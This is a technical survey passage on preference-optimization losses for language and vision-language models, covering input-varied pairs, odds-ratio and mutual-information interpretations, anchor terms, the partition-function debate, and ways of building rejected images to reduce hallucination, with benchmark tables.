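The first grouping adds the two response margins, which measure how far the right response leads in each context. The second adds the two input margins, which measure how much higher each response scores in its own context than in the other. Zhang and colleagues train on −log σ(D), writing D as half the sum of all four margins.

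Equal sums do not mean equal parts. Suppose training produces these implicit rewards:

| Implicit reward | "30 days" | "14 days" |
|---|---|---|
| Document A | 0 | 1 |
| Document B | −3 | 2 |

Both input comparisons give the correct order. "30 days" scores 3 higher under document A than under document B, and "14 days" scores 1 higher under B than under A. The double difference is also positive, at 4. But under A, the wrong response, "14 days", still scores 1 higher than "30 days".

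Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives each of these two answers a probability of 10% under either document, with the rest spread over other wordings. Under A, the trained model then gives "30 days" 10% and "14 days" 27%. Under B, it gives "30 days" 0.5% and "14 days" 74%. Training has made "14 days" more likely under both documents, and much more likely under B, which supports it. The model therefore uses the document, but not enough to favor the correct answer under A.

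On this model, the double-difference loss is 0.018, close to its minimum of zero, and the two input comparisons have losses of 0.049 and 0.313. Only the response comparison under document A detects the fault, with a loss of 1.313.

A customer brings one document and gets one response, so performance in use depends on the response margins. In the simple case with only two possible responses and an even-handed reference model, getting both rows right guarantees that both columns are right, because the probability of "30 days" must then be above one half under A and below one half under B. The reverse does not hold, since a model that answers "30 days" 90% of the time under A and 80% of the time under B has both columns right but the row for B wrong.

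Liu and colleagues therefore train on the two response comparisons separately, so that a large margin in one context cannot offset a negative margin in the other. They also penalize the squared difference between the two margins, reasoning that two nearly identical images should produce similar margins. In the table above, the response margins are −1 and 5, so the penalty would be 36. If the margins were equal and still added up to 4, each would be 2, and the model would prefer the right response in both rows.

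Even a correct response margin measures only change since the start of training. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) stresses that DPO's implicit decision compares ratios to the reference model, rather than raw probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives "14 days" a probability of 90% and "30 days" 5% under document A, and training moves these to 80% and 15%. The implicit reward now favors "30 days", but the model still tells most customers "14 days".

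### Odds ratios and mutual information

Divided by β, the double difference is the change in a familiar statistic. The odds ratio of a two-by-two table multiplies the matched cells and divides by the mismatched ones:

D/β = log[ π(y₁|x₁) · π(y₂|x₂) / ( π(y₂|x₁) · π(y₁|x₂) ) ] − (the same expression for π_ref)

Medical researchers use the same ratio to test whether a treatment and an outcome are associated. A log odds ratio of zero means that the relative odds of the two responses are the same under both documents. In the worked example, the log odds ratio is zero for the reference model and 4 for the best model, which is an odds ratio of about 55.

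The odds ratio and mutual information both measure association, but only mutual information depends on how common each response is. Mutual information is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the response, and it is zero when the two are independent. With two equally common contexts and two possible responses, its maximum is 1 bit. Three models with the same double difference of 4 show how much the two measures can differ.

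| "30 days" under A | "30 days" under B | Double difference | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 12% | 4 | 0.47 bits |
| 97% | 36% | 4 | 0.35 bits |
| 99.9% | 94.8% | 4 | 0.02 bits |

The last model is useless to anyone with a 14-day policy, though the double-difference loss rates it exactly as highly as the first.

A comparison between contexts has its own link to mutual information. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, set out to make a model follow a constitution, which here means a short list of behavioral principles. They had a language model write principles and their opposites, sampled several constitutions from them, and had the model in training answer each query under each constitution. Their objective has one part that contrasts responses under a fixed constitution and another that contrasts constitutions for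 a fixed response. With two constitutions, x₁ and x₂, the second part for response y₁ is

log( π(y₁|x₁) / ½[ π(y₁|x₁) + π(y₁|x₂) ] ) = log 2 + log σ( log π(y₁|x₁) − log π(y₁|x₂) )

Apart from the constant log 2, this is the column loss with its sign reversed, β set to 1 and the reference model removed. Fränken and colleagues derive it as a lower bound on the mutual information between constitution and response, using InfoNCE, a standard family of bounds. The derivation involves no reward and therefore no partition function, but it assumes that the responses come from the model itself. On a fixed dataset of responses from another source, the loss still trains the model to separate contexts, but its value no longer bounds the trained model's mutual information.

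The method worked on a small scale without any human preference labels. After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model beat its untrained version in 66% of comparisons on requests for help and 77% on harmful requests. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, with a correction for length.

Mutual information does not measure whether responses are correct, however. A chatbot that gave each customer the other document's refund period 88% of the time would also score 0.47 bits. So would one that answered "blue" under A and "green" under B with the same reliability. Fränken and colleagues warn that pushing their objective too far produces "gibberish", and they took few training steps in the early rounds to keep the model near its starting point. They also rely on a base model that already tends somewhat to answer in line with its constitution. The double difference can be negative, and it is −4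 for the chatbot with the documents swapped. Its sign comes from the labels, so the quality of an input-varied dataset is limited by how accurately it records which response belongs to which context.

### Winning by lowering probabilities

Suppose a dataset uses only the first column of the refund table, so document A is always the preferred context for "30 days" and document B is always the rejected one. The loss on these pairs is one-sided, so a model can satisfy it without learning the answer under B.

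In the earlier example with β = 0.1, training moved the probability of "30 days" from 0.5 to 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, for a loss of 0.626. A worse model might give "30 days" a probability of 0.4 under A and 0.05 under B. It is less likely to give the right answer under A than before training, but its loss is lower, at 0.595, because the ratio between the two probabilities is 8 instead of 4. The loss also doesn't depend on whether "14 days", "60 days" or a refusal replaces "30 days" under B.

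Ordinary DPO can lower both probabilities in a pair too. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, work out when this happens. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A small training step that puts weight d⁺ on raising the first and d⁻ on lowering the second changes them at these rates:

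preferred: d⁺ ‖s⁺‖² − d⁻ ⟨s⁺, s⁻⟩

rejected: d⁺ ⟨s⁺, s⁻⟩ − d⁻ ‖s⁻‖²

The inner product ⟨s⁺, s⁻⟩ measures how much the two gradients point in the same direction. If it is large, lowering the probability of the rejected text also lowers that of the preferred text. DPO always gives the two gradients equal weights, d⁺ = d⁻. If both weights are 1, the preferred gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 1.5, and their cosine similarity is 0.8, then the preferred log-probability changes at a rate of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one at 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05, so both fall while the gap between them widens.

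Chen and colleagues analyze two responses to one prompt, but the algebra applies to any two log-probabilities. Input-varied pairs seem especially exposed to the same problem because their two halves are likely to have very similar gradients. Both halves contain the same response and, when the edit is minimal, nearly the same context.

*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* describes the same decline in terms of raw probabilities. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the loss becomes far more sensitive to it than to the preferred response's probability, and the two responses usually share many words. The paper also interprets DPO as raising a bound on the mutual information between the trained model and an imagined source of preferred responses, so the context plays no special part.

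An anchor term is the usual remedy. Liu and colleagues add

L_anchor = −log σ( r̂(x₁, y) − δ )

for each preferred combination. With δ = 0, their setting, the term charges the model for any fall in the preferred response's probability below the reference level and gives it some credit for a rise. For the two models above, the anchor adds 0.704 to the loss of the worse one and 0.670 to that of the better one. The totals become 1.299 and 1.296, so the better model now wins, narrowly. A developer who wants more protection has to give the anchor more weight.

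Too much weight on the anchor can raise the rejected log-probability as well as the preferred one. At the start of training, an anchor with the same weight as the comparison doubles d⁺. In the numerical example, the preferred log-probability then rises at a rate of 0.8 and the rejected one at 0.15. The preferred log-probability rises while the rejected one falls only if d⁺ is between 1.2 and 1.875 times d⁻. Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band and adjust the two weights during training to stay inside it.

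Experiments support using anchors, at least where the main loss compares responses. When Deng and colleagues removed theirs, the average score over five image benchmarks fell from 63.35 to 61.15, the largest drop from removing any single component. Removing the anchor from Liu and colleagues' method raised the hallucination rate on MMHalBench from 42.7% to 59.4%. However, MMHalBench has only 96 images, so the difference is 16 images, and removing the anchor also improved the score on another benchmark, MMStar, from 34.8 to 36.2.

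*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) penalizes any change in the combined probability of the two training responses. Suppose a model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the training data contains only a preference for B over A. Without the penalty, A and B could both become less likely, which would make C more likely even though no training preference favors it. With the penalty, any probability A loses has to go to B. This works because A and B are responses to the same input. In a pair that varies the input, the two probabilities are conditioned on different inputs and have no shared total to preserve. The penalty would have to apply to each input separately, which again requires a second response.

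Im and colleagues also found that a few tokens account for much of the decline. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, DPO changed the log-probability of most tokens by less than 2.5, but the worst token in a response typically fell by about 10. For a refund document whose only edit is the number, such a concentrated drop could be desirable if it falls on "30" under document B, but an anchor on the whole response cannot detect whether it does.

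### Does the missing term make the loss unsound?

Deng and colleagues argue that the omitted ratio shifts the decision boundary of each training example by an arbitrary and uncontrollable amount. Liu and colleagues argue that the ratio contains information about how well the reference model handles each context, and that methods without it give too much weight to some images and too little to others.

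The gradients that Liu and colleagues calculate suggest the milder conclusion that omitting the missing term doesn't change the direction of any individual pair's training step. If u is the gap between the implicit rewards and k is the missing term, the step has size σ(−(u + k)) with the term and σ(−u) without it. Omitting k therefore changes how strongly each pair affects training and when it stops having an effect, which also changes the balance among pairs.

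Whether the correct k would improve that balance depends on where the label came from. In the worked example with a bonus of 5, k is −5. At the best model's gap of 2, the uncorrected loss gives a step size of only 0.12. The corrected loss gives 0.95, because the bonus, which has nothing to do with refunds, still outweighs the gap. A step that large would make sense if raters had compared total rewards, since a vote for A would then be surprising evidence. But if a researcher created the label by editing the document, the bonus played no part in it, and the correction would drive the model far past the right answer.

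One can also choose rewards for which k is zero. Im and colleagues point out that a language model's probabilities always sum to 1, so the partition function of its implicit reward is 1 in every context. The uncorrected loss is therefore an exact Bradley–Terry loss for the normalized reward, r − V. The choice of reward also explains why the critics disagree about Z. Liu and colleagues treat it as constant during training because they have the fixed true reward in mind, whereas Deng and colleagues say it depends on the model because DPO has only an implicit reward to put into the formula.

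Research on robots and simulated agents offers a reason to think that people sometimes judge by r − V. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) builds on the idea that people compare regret, the amount by which a choice falls short of the best one available in that situation. Suppose an agent earns a reward only for reaching a goal, and neither of two short paths gets there. Their total rewards are equal, but a person would probably prefer the path that heads towards the goal. In the refund case, a rater who thinks in terms of regret considers how far "30 days" falls short of the best response to each document. The bonus raises "30 days" and the best response to B by the same amount, so it does not affect the rater's judgement.

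Hejna and colleagues prove that, under this account of preferences, a loss on differences in log-probability recovers the best policy given unlimited data, even when the two behaviors start from different situations. The loss is an instance of noise-contrastive estimation, an established technique for learning to tell real examples from decoys. The guarantee is weaker with limited data because many policies can reach the same minimum, including some that favor actions absent from the data. This is another form of the problem with one-sided losses.

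Pairs of responses to the same prompt cannot show whether people's preferences follow regret or total reward. When two behaviors share a starting point, the value of that point cancels from the comparison of regrets, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows. If they also run to completion without chance events, comparing regrets is the same as comparing total rewards, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). A prompt with two finished responses meets those conditions. The two accounts make different predictions only when the contexts differ, and evidence about agents on short paths is weak support for claims about how people compare refund documents. The choice between accounts can also arise for two responses to the same prompt if they are scored word by word, because the preceding text differs after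 the first word on which they differ. *TokenRatio* (2026) offers a version for each account, one that scores the value of each next token and one that scores its advantage over the text so far.

Developers who want to compare total rewards can estimate V(x). Richemond and colleagues do so for data in which each response has its own rating, such as a thumbs-up, so V(x) does not cancel. They train a second function alongside the language model to minimize the squared error in r = V + r̂, and they prove that the pair of functions has a single optimum. In their tests on small T5 models, a V that depended on the prompt beat a single number for the whole batch in 54.9% of comparisons when the two functions had separate networks, but in only 45.2% when they shared one. A separately trained reward model avoids the problem because it scores each context and response directly and has no partition function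 to omit.

Deng and colleagues tried to measure the harm. With one image per prompt, models trained with a loss that compared images scored lower than models trained with one that compared responses. The gap was 1.97 points when the contrasting images came from an image generator and 0.56 points when they were careful edits of the originals. But the partition function Z is not the only difference between the two losses. Comparing images also permits the fault in the four-cell example, where both input comparisons are correct but the wrong response still scores higher. The experiment therefore shows that image comparisons are a poor replacement for response comparisons, but not how much of the drop is due to Z.

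Their main results are a better test. The table gives average scores over five benchmarks for two 7-billion-parameter vision-language models. *mDPO* and the symmetrical method of Wu and colleagues include comparisons between images and leave out the partition function. The method of Liu and colleagues, tested here without one of its usual terms, compares responses under both images, so the partition function cancels.

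| Model and contrasting images | DPO | *mDPO* | Wu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, generated | 60.32 | 61.64 | 60.81 | 61.50 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited | 60.40 | 62.02 | 61.41 | 62.11 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, generated | 64.97 | 65.70 | 66.00 | 65.88 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, edited | 66.08 | 66.24 | 66.34 | 66.13 |

Both of the supposedly unsound methods beat DPO in every row. *mDPO* and the method of Liu and colleagues are never more than 0.18 points apart, and each leads twice. Deng and colleagues' method, which removes the term by placing both images in one shared context, scored highest in every row, by between 0.26 and 1.24 points. It also adds a distillation loss and scores some words separately, so its lead does not isolate the effect of the partition function either. The methods that omit the term do not trail the one that cancels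 it, as they should if the missing term did serious harm to pairs with constructed labels.

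## Changing the image while the description stays fixed

Most tests of input-varied pairs use images, because a researcher can swap or damage a picture without changing the text. If the question is "How many dogs are there?" and the answer is "Two", a photograph of two dogs is paired with a picture that fits the answer less well. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers changed how they make this second picture and how the loss uses it.

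### A crop as the rejected image

*mDPO* kept ordinary DPO and added a comparison between the original picture m and a random crop m_c of up to 20% of it:

L_image = −log σ( r̂(m, q, y⁺) − r̂(m_c, q, y⁺) )

Here q is the question and y⁺ is the preferred response. The full loss is the sum of this term, the DPO loss and an anchor on y⁺. The group trained Bunny-v1.0-3B on the same 10,000 preference pairs separately with DPO and with the full loss. Besides MMHalBench, they tested the models on Object HalBench and AMBER, which check the objects a model mentions against the objects in the picture.

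| Measure | Before training | DPO | *mDPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench score, 0 to 6 | 2.11 | 2.28 | 2.96 |
| MMHalBench, responses with hallucinations | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| Object HalBench, responses with an invented object | 43.0% | 44.3% | 27.0% |
| AMBER, invented objects among those mentioned | 9.8% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| AMBER, responses with hallucinations | 64.9% | 58.9% | 37.7% |
| AMBER, real objects mentioned (coverage) | 75.6% | 74.1% | 67.4% |

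Human experts who compared the two trained models on MMHalBench preferred the DPO model's response in 11% of cases. About half of the gain over DPO on that benchmark comes from one of its eight question types, questions with a false premise about the picture. The average score on these rose from 1.50 to 4.17. On questions about attributes, the score fell slightly, from 3.25 to 3.08. The untrained model had scored 3.92 on those questions.

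The trained model also leaves more out. By a rough conversion of the AMBER figures, for every 100 real objects the original model names about 76 and invents about 8, while the trained one names about 67 and invents 3 or 4. Training therefore removed about eight true mentions along with about five false ones. *mDPO* calls the loss of coverage minor. That is fair for someone who mainly fears false statements, but less so for someone who relies on the description to know what is there. The loss isn't inevitable, since on LLaVA-v1.5-7B coverage rose from 51.8% to 52.4% while the share of invented objects fell from 7.4% to 4.4%.

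A crop removes evidence but rarely contradicts the response. A crop that keeps a fifth of the dog photograph may show only grass, so that no number is right. If it happens to contain both dogs, "Two" is still correct and the preference label is wrong.

### Giving each picture its own answer

Wu and colleagues object that a cropped or noisy picture looks different from a whole one, so a model can satisfy the loss by rejecting damaged pictures without checking them against the text. Their method, S-VCO, uses a second picture with its own correct response, such as a photograph of three dogs. The two pictures then form a symmetric pair. The method also splits each comparison at a midpoint, the implicit reward of the response with no picture at all, written ∅:

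L_attend = −log σ( r̂(m₁, y₁) − r̂(∅, y₁) )

L_reject = −log σ( r̂(∅, y₁) − r̂(m₂, y₁) )

The full loss adds the same two terms for y₂ with the pictures exchanged. The attend and reject margins add up to the margin of a plain comparison between the pictures, but a large margin in one term can't offset a negative margin in the other. If the attend margin is −1 and the reject margin is 4, a plain comparison has a margin of 3 and a loss of only 0.049, even though "Two" has a lower implicit reward with the right photograph than with no photograph. The attend term alone has a loss of 1.313. Because the method has no anchor, all three implicit rewards can still fall together.

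Wu and colleagues drew on two collections with about 128,000 pairs of pictures that differ in an object, an attribute, a count or a position. They kept pairs whose similarity was above 0.7 under a CLIP-type encoder but below 0.5 under DINOv2. Vision-language models use CLIP-type encoders, which learn to match pictures with captions, whereas DINOv2 learns from pictures alone. The filter therefore selected pairs that differ visibly but that the kind of encoder inside the model barely separates. They did not apply it to pairs that swap left and right. GPT-4o then turned the captions into a question with two contrasting responses, and the final set had 11,149 pairs.

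S-VCO reduced the share of MMHalBench responses with hallucinations from 57% to 46% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 46% to 35% on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B. Wu and colleagues also measured how much each benchmark depends on vision by removing the pictures and seeing how far the second model's score dropped. They found larger gains on benchmarks that depend more on vision. Scores on the three most dependent benchmarks rose from 2.74 to 3.28 on MMHalBench, from 74.5 to 85.0 on LLaVABench and from 41.0 to 44.0 on MM-Vet. On ScienceQA, where pictures hardly matter, the score fell from 74.8 to 73.9.

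Better grounding would produce that trend, but some of the gain may come from the wording of the answers. GPT-4o helped write the training responses, and GPT-4 graded free-form answers on all three of the most visually dependent benchmarks, whereas the other benchmarks count correct answers. DPO on the same data, with no comparison between images, raised the LLaVABench score to 83.5, which is most of the gain S-VCO made in reaching 85.0.

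The evidence for making the loss symmetric is clearer. When Wu and colleagues dropped the half of the loss that trains the model to prefer the second picture, the average improvement over the untrained model fell from 8.6% to 6.0%. Many of the second pictures come from image generators or editors, so a one-sided loss rewards the model for recognizing synthetic images and rejecting them. With both halves, rejecting the synthetic image is wrong in half the comparisons.

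### Editing one detail

Liu and colleagues avoided image generators by using CLIP similarity to pair each photograph with another real one. A vision-language model wrote a detailed caption of each photograph. A text model then compared the claims in sampled answers with the caption, and rewrote those that agreed with it as a good response and those that conflicted with it as a bad one. The good response for one photograph serves as the rejected response for the other. But two real photographs of dogs differ in lighting, background, breed and angle, so a response of any length will conflict with the wrong photograph in several ways.

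Deng and colleagues edit the original photograph instead. A planning model looks for a specific false detail in the rejected response and writes an instruction for an image editor to make it true. If the rejected response mentions a third dog, the editor adds one. If the rejected response contains no suitable error, the planner picks a detail from the good response and has the editor contradict it. The planner then changes only the affected words of the good response, such as "two dogs" to "three dogs". A model checks the result and discards failed edits. This produced 19,453 usable pairs from about 21,400 originals. The average CLIP similarity between the two pictures was 94.7, compared with 72.9 for pictures generated from text.

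Their training method, IC-VCO, places both photographs in the context in random order and adds an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". "Two" is the preferred response when the instruction refers to the photograph of two dogs, and "Three" is preferred when it refers to the edited photograph. The two contexts contain the same pictures and differ in only one word of the instruction, so they form a symmetric pair with a minimal edit, now in the text instead of the image. Each comparison is between two responses, so the partition function cancels.

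People usually show a model one photograph, so the method also trains on single pictures. A distillation term pulls the single-picture preferences towards the two-picture ones when those are correct and more confident. With the edited data, the average over five benchmarks rose from 59.14 to 63.35 on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and from 62.46 to 66.82 on LLaVA-OneVision. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, the average was 62.69 without the single-picture part and 63.04 without distillation. Deng and colleagues did not report a run without the two-picture part, the method's distinguishing feature, so the value of the shared context remains uncertain.

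The two models got worse at one ability, answering AMBER's questions about relations between objects, where their scores fell from 74.5 to 70.5 and from 76.0 to 74.0. Deng and colleagues suggest that this may be because only 828 of the edits concern relations. That cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave scored 76.2 with DPO and 79.2 with S-VCO when trained on the same edits.

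### Editing in the model's own mistakes

In *DreamRealm*, Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026) start from the errors of the model they intend to train, Qwen3.5-9B, because even a precise edit can concern a detail that the model never gets wrong. They sample many answers to each question at high temperature and add plausible alternatives, such as a different number of dogs. They then rank the wrong answers by how likely the model is to give them. For the most likely ones, an image editor changes the photograph so that the wrong answer becomes right. In the strictest check, a second model answers the question from the edited picture without seeing the intended answer, and its answer must match the intended one. Human reviewers approved 28,960 edits.

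For n pictures and their n responses, the loss uses every combination. Let S_ij be the average log-probability per word fragment, or token, of response j beside picture i. One term compares the responses to each picture. The other compares the pictures for each response:

L_column = −(1/n) Σ_j log[ exp(S_jj/τ) / Σ_i exp(S_ij/τ) ]

For two pictures, this is the average of two column losses, with 1/τ in place of β and no reference model. A further term raises the probability of each matching combination.

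Training raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and false assumptions, from 71.0% to 78.2%. On MMVP, which asks about pairs of similar pictures, accuracy on single pictures rose from 80.0% to 86.7%, and the share of pairs with both pictures answered correctly rose from 63.3% to 74.7%. If errors on the two pictures were independent, that share would be 75.1%, so the model shows little sign of giving one answer to both pictures. The share of MMHalBench responses with hallucinations fell from 47.9% to 27.1%.

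When Cui and colleagues trained three other models on Qwen3.5-9B's mistakes, HallusionBench accuracy rose by 4.3, 1.8 and 0.7 points, compared with 7.3 for Qwen3.5-9B. This fits the idea that a model benefits most from training on its own errors, though the models also differ in other ways.

### Insensitivity across images and within one

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, also damage the picture but choose the damage more carefully. They make 30 versions of a photograph, each with a random 9% hidden, and keep the one that CLIP rates least similar to the original. Since every version hides the same amount, the least similar one has probably lost the most important content.

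They also distinguish two ways in which a model can neglect pictures. Across-image insensitivity means that its preference between two responses is nearly the same whichever picture it has. Within-image insensitivity means that it cannot separate important details of one picture from unimportant ones, as when it mistakes a screwdriver for a toilet brush. To make this precise, they define two quantities, here with the question left out:

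ℓ(m, y) = log π(y | m) − log π(y)

G(m) = log π(y⁺ | m) − log π(y⁻ | m)

The first is the amount by which picture m makes response y more likely than it is without a picture. The second is the model's preference for the better response y⁺ over the worse one y⁻ when it has picture m. G(m) splits into a part that exists without any picture and a part that the picture adds:

G(m) = [ log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) ] + [ ℓ(m, y⁺) − ℓ(m, y⁻) ]

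A model is insensitive across images if G(m) − G(m′) ≤ δ for a tiny δ, where m is the original picture and m′ the damaged one. This difference is the log odds ratio for the two pictures and two responses. A model is insensitive within an image if ℓ(m, y⁺) and ℓ(m, y⁻) are nearly equal. The second name fits its condition less well, because the condition compares two responses rather than regions or details of the picture.

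The first theorem of Feng and colleagues restates its own assumption. From a small difference between G(m) and G(m′), they conclude that the part added by the picture also differs little, but the part without a picture is identical in both and cancels, so the two differences are the same. The inequality is also one-sided. If a model strongly preferred the wrong response under the original picture, G(m) − G(m′) would be a large negative number, and the model would count as insensitive even though the picture affects it a great deal.

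The second theorem also assumes that each response is about as likely, to within ε, with the damaged picture as with no picture. Its conclusion is that the original picture favors neither response by more than δ + 2ε. This would follow if the first theorem's inequality held in both directions, but it is stated in only one. The added assumption is also doubtful for these pictures, because only 9% of the photograph is hidden. It would be more plausible if the whole picture were blacked out.

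Feng and colleagues then argue that their loss provably reduces both kinds of insensitivity, because it widens the gap between responses and the gap between pictures. The following invented log-probabilities are a counterexample.

| Log-probability | Better response | Worse response |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | −1 | −4 |
| Damaged picture | −4 | −7 |

The better response scores 3 higher than the worse one with the original picture, and 3 higher with the original picture than with the damaged one, so both comparisons in the loss are satisfied. Yet G is 3 for both pictures, so the model is completely insensitive across images. If it also prefers the better response by 3 with no picture, it is insensitive within the image too. It has learned a fixed preference between the responses and to make every response less likely when a picture is damaged. The same pattern satisfies the two comparisons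 in *mDPO*. A symmetric pair excludes it, because the other response has to score higher with the second picture.

The version that Feng and colleagues tested drops the reference model, averages log-probabilities over tokens and stops training on a pair once its margin reaches a target. The target for pictures is 4.5, so the average token must be about 90 times as likely with the original picture as with the masked copy. Few pairs can reach this target because many words in a response, such as "the", do not depend on the picture. The picture term therefore probably keeps training the model on nearly all pairs.

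Hallucination fell sharply on LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The MMHalBench score rose from 2.11 to 3.02, and the share of Object HalBench responses with an invented object fell from 53.6% to 4.3%. AMBER coverage also fell, from 51.0% to 46.7%, though a model with 13 billion parameters lost only one point. Most of the MMHalBench gain did not depend on the damaged pictures, since training without them already gave a score of 2.81. Adding them reduced the share of responses with hallucinations from 38% to 36%, or about two of the 96 questions.

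### What a model can learn from each kind of rejected image

*MCM-DPO* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) deals with alt-text, the short descriptions that let blind people follow images online. On social media, a good description depends on the accompanying post as well as the image, because the post may name a character whom the image alone does not identify. The method therefore makes seven comparisons, varying the response, the image and the post one at a time, in every combination of two, and all together. A rejected post is the text of another post chosen at random.

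On Pinterest images, an ordinary fine-tuned model scored 99 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with the user's description. DPO raised this to 158, *mDPO* to 184 and the seven-part method to 208. On Twitter, the corresponding scores were 145, 146, 153 and 159. People preferred the seven-part method's descriptions to DPO's in 39% of comparisons, and preferred DPO's in 10%.

The comparison in which everything changes mattered most, since removing it cut the Pinterest score from 208 to 165. That comparison cannot teach a model which part of its context matters, because any one of the three differences is enough to pick the winner. Users had written the preferred descriptions and Gemini the rejected ones, so a model that learned to write more like a user and less like Gemini would also score higher on overlap with users' descriptions. The AMBER hallucination test is better evidence of grounding.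 The share of responses with hallucinations fell from 48.6% to 27.9%, compared with 38.9% for DPO, and coverage stayed at about 61%.

Each way of making a rejected image leaves its own shortcut.

| Rejected image | How a model can recognize it without checking the response |
|---|---|
| Black rectangle | There is no picture |
| Crop, mask, noise or rotation | The picture is damaged or tilted |
| Random other picture | It shows a different subject |
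| Similar real picture | The scene differs in many ways |
| Picture generated from text | The style and background have changed |
| Local edit | The editor may have left traces |

For the last three, a symmetric loss removes the simplest form of the shortcut, because each picture is preferred for one response. It can't do this for a black rectangle or a crop, because these usually have no matching description.

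Three groups compared kinds of rejected images while keeping the rest of their method fixed. The models and data differ between columns, so results are comparable only within a column.

| Rejected image | *mDPO*, MMHalBench score | Fu and colleagues, CIDEr | Feng and colleagues, MMHalBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison of images | 2.36 | not tested | 2.81 |
| Random other picture | 2.81 | 194.7 | not tested |
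| Black rectangle | not tested | 200.4 | 2.90 |
| Rotation | not tested | 191.4 | 2.47 |
| Crop | 2.96 | 205.2 | 2.69 |
| Noise | not tested | 208.0 | not tested |
| Most damaging 9% mask | not tested | not tested | 3.02 |

Rotation did worst in both tests that included it, probably because the rotated image is wrongly labeled as a mismatch for the description. A tilted photograph of two dogs still shows two dogs, so training pushes the model to lower the probability of a correct answer. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, rotation and cropping gave lower scores than training with no image comparison. A poorly chosen rejected image can therefore be worse than none, although a benchmark with 96 questions is too small to measure small differences reliably.

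Fu and colleagues conclude that rejected images should generally resemble the originals, but their results on noise are more complicated. The score was 188 with light noise, peaked at 208 with heavy noise, and was still 204 at the heaviest setting. A lightly damaged picture probably still supports the description, so the label is again false. Pictures with little left to see work almost as well as the best setting, which suggests that the model does not learn much about fine detail from this comparison. All four scores for random pictures are identical to those for a model trained without the comparisons that vary two things at once, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

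Among pictures that have their own correct answer, locally edited ones worked better than generated ones. Deng and colleagues compared the two kinds using six training methods on two models. In every case, the average score was higher with the edited pictures, by between 0.08 and 1.23 points. The edited pairs were also harder to rank correctly during training, which is what we would expect if the generated pictures offered an easy shortcut. The comparison didn't include retrieved photographs, so it doesn't show whether two similar real pictures would work better than an edit.

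### How much comes from the data

Wu and colleagues trained with several losses on ordinary preference data and on their matched pictures, so their experiments show roughly how much of the gain comes from better pairs and how much from better losses. The table gives the average improvement over the untrained model.

| Loss and data | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, ordinary data | +0.8% | −0.1% |
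| *mDPO*, ordinary data | +2.3% | +1.9% |
| DPO, matched pictures | +7.5% | +4.7% |
| *mDPO*, matched pictures | +1.4% | +4.7% |
| S-VCO, matched pictures | +12.2% | +8.6% |

The first model gained 11.4 points when training changed from DPO on ordinary data to S-VCO on matched pictures. Changing the data while keeping DPO accounts for 6.7 of those points, or 59%, and the share for the second model is 55%. These shares are approximate, partly because Wu and colleagues used different learning rates for the two datasets and reported whichever checkpoint scored best on the benchmarks. The low figure for *mDPO* on matched pictures comes from a run with an especially low learning rate, which they chose for stability.

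The loss matters too. Training the second model with S-VCO on a random sample of the original picture pairs, without the filter or the rewritten text, still produced a 6.8% gain, more than DPO achieved with the finished dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning on correctly matched pictures and responses, with no comparisons, lowered the average by 2.0%.

In the experiment of Deng and colleagues, both datasets already contain matched pictures, so changing the data only replaces generated pictures with edited ones.

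| Model | DPO, generated | DPO, edited | IC-VCO, generated | IC-VCO, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | 60.32 | 60.40 | 62.83 | 63.35 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 64.97 | 66.08 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

Here the edits' share of the gain depends on which change comes first. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, the edits account for 0.08 to 0.52 points of the 3.03-point total gain. On LLaVA-OneVision, they account for 0.56 to 1.11 points of 1.85. These figures include more than the effect of the pictures, because with edited data every method also scored the changed words separately. Removing that feature from IC-VCO lowered its score on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave by 0.25 points, about half of what it had gained from the edits.

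Comparing images also explains only part of the gain from the loss. Without its anchor, IC-VCO was only 0.75 points above DPO on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave. On the same model with the edited data, *mDPO* and the method of Liu and colleagues, which both have anchors, beat S-VCO, which doesn't. On LLaVA-OneVision, S-VCO was slightly ahead of both, so the anchor does not explain everything. In the original tests of *mDPO* on Bunny, the image comparison alone added 0.22 to DPO's MMHalBench score and the anchor alone added 0.08, but together they added 0.68. This may be because, without the anchor, the model can satisfy the image comparison by making the right response less likely with both images.

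Cui and colleagues ran the most recent experiments to separate the effects of the data and the loss, using a much stronger model. They first kept their own loss and changed the data, then kept their data and changed the loss.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | HallusionBench accuracy | MMVP joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 63.3% |
| Their loss, original pictures only | 61.8% | 62.7% |
| Their loss, edits not based on the model's errors | 69.4% | 69.3% |
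| Their loss, edits based on errors it had made | 73.9% | 74.0% |
| Their loss, full data | 78.2% | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuning without comparisons, full data | 73.2% | 68.7% |
| DPO, full data | 67.7% | 74.0% |

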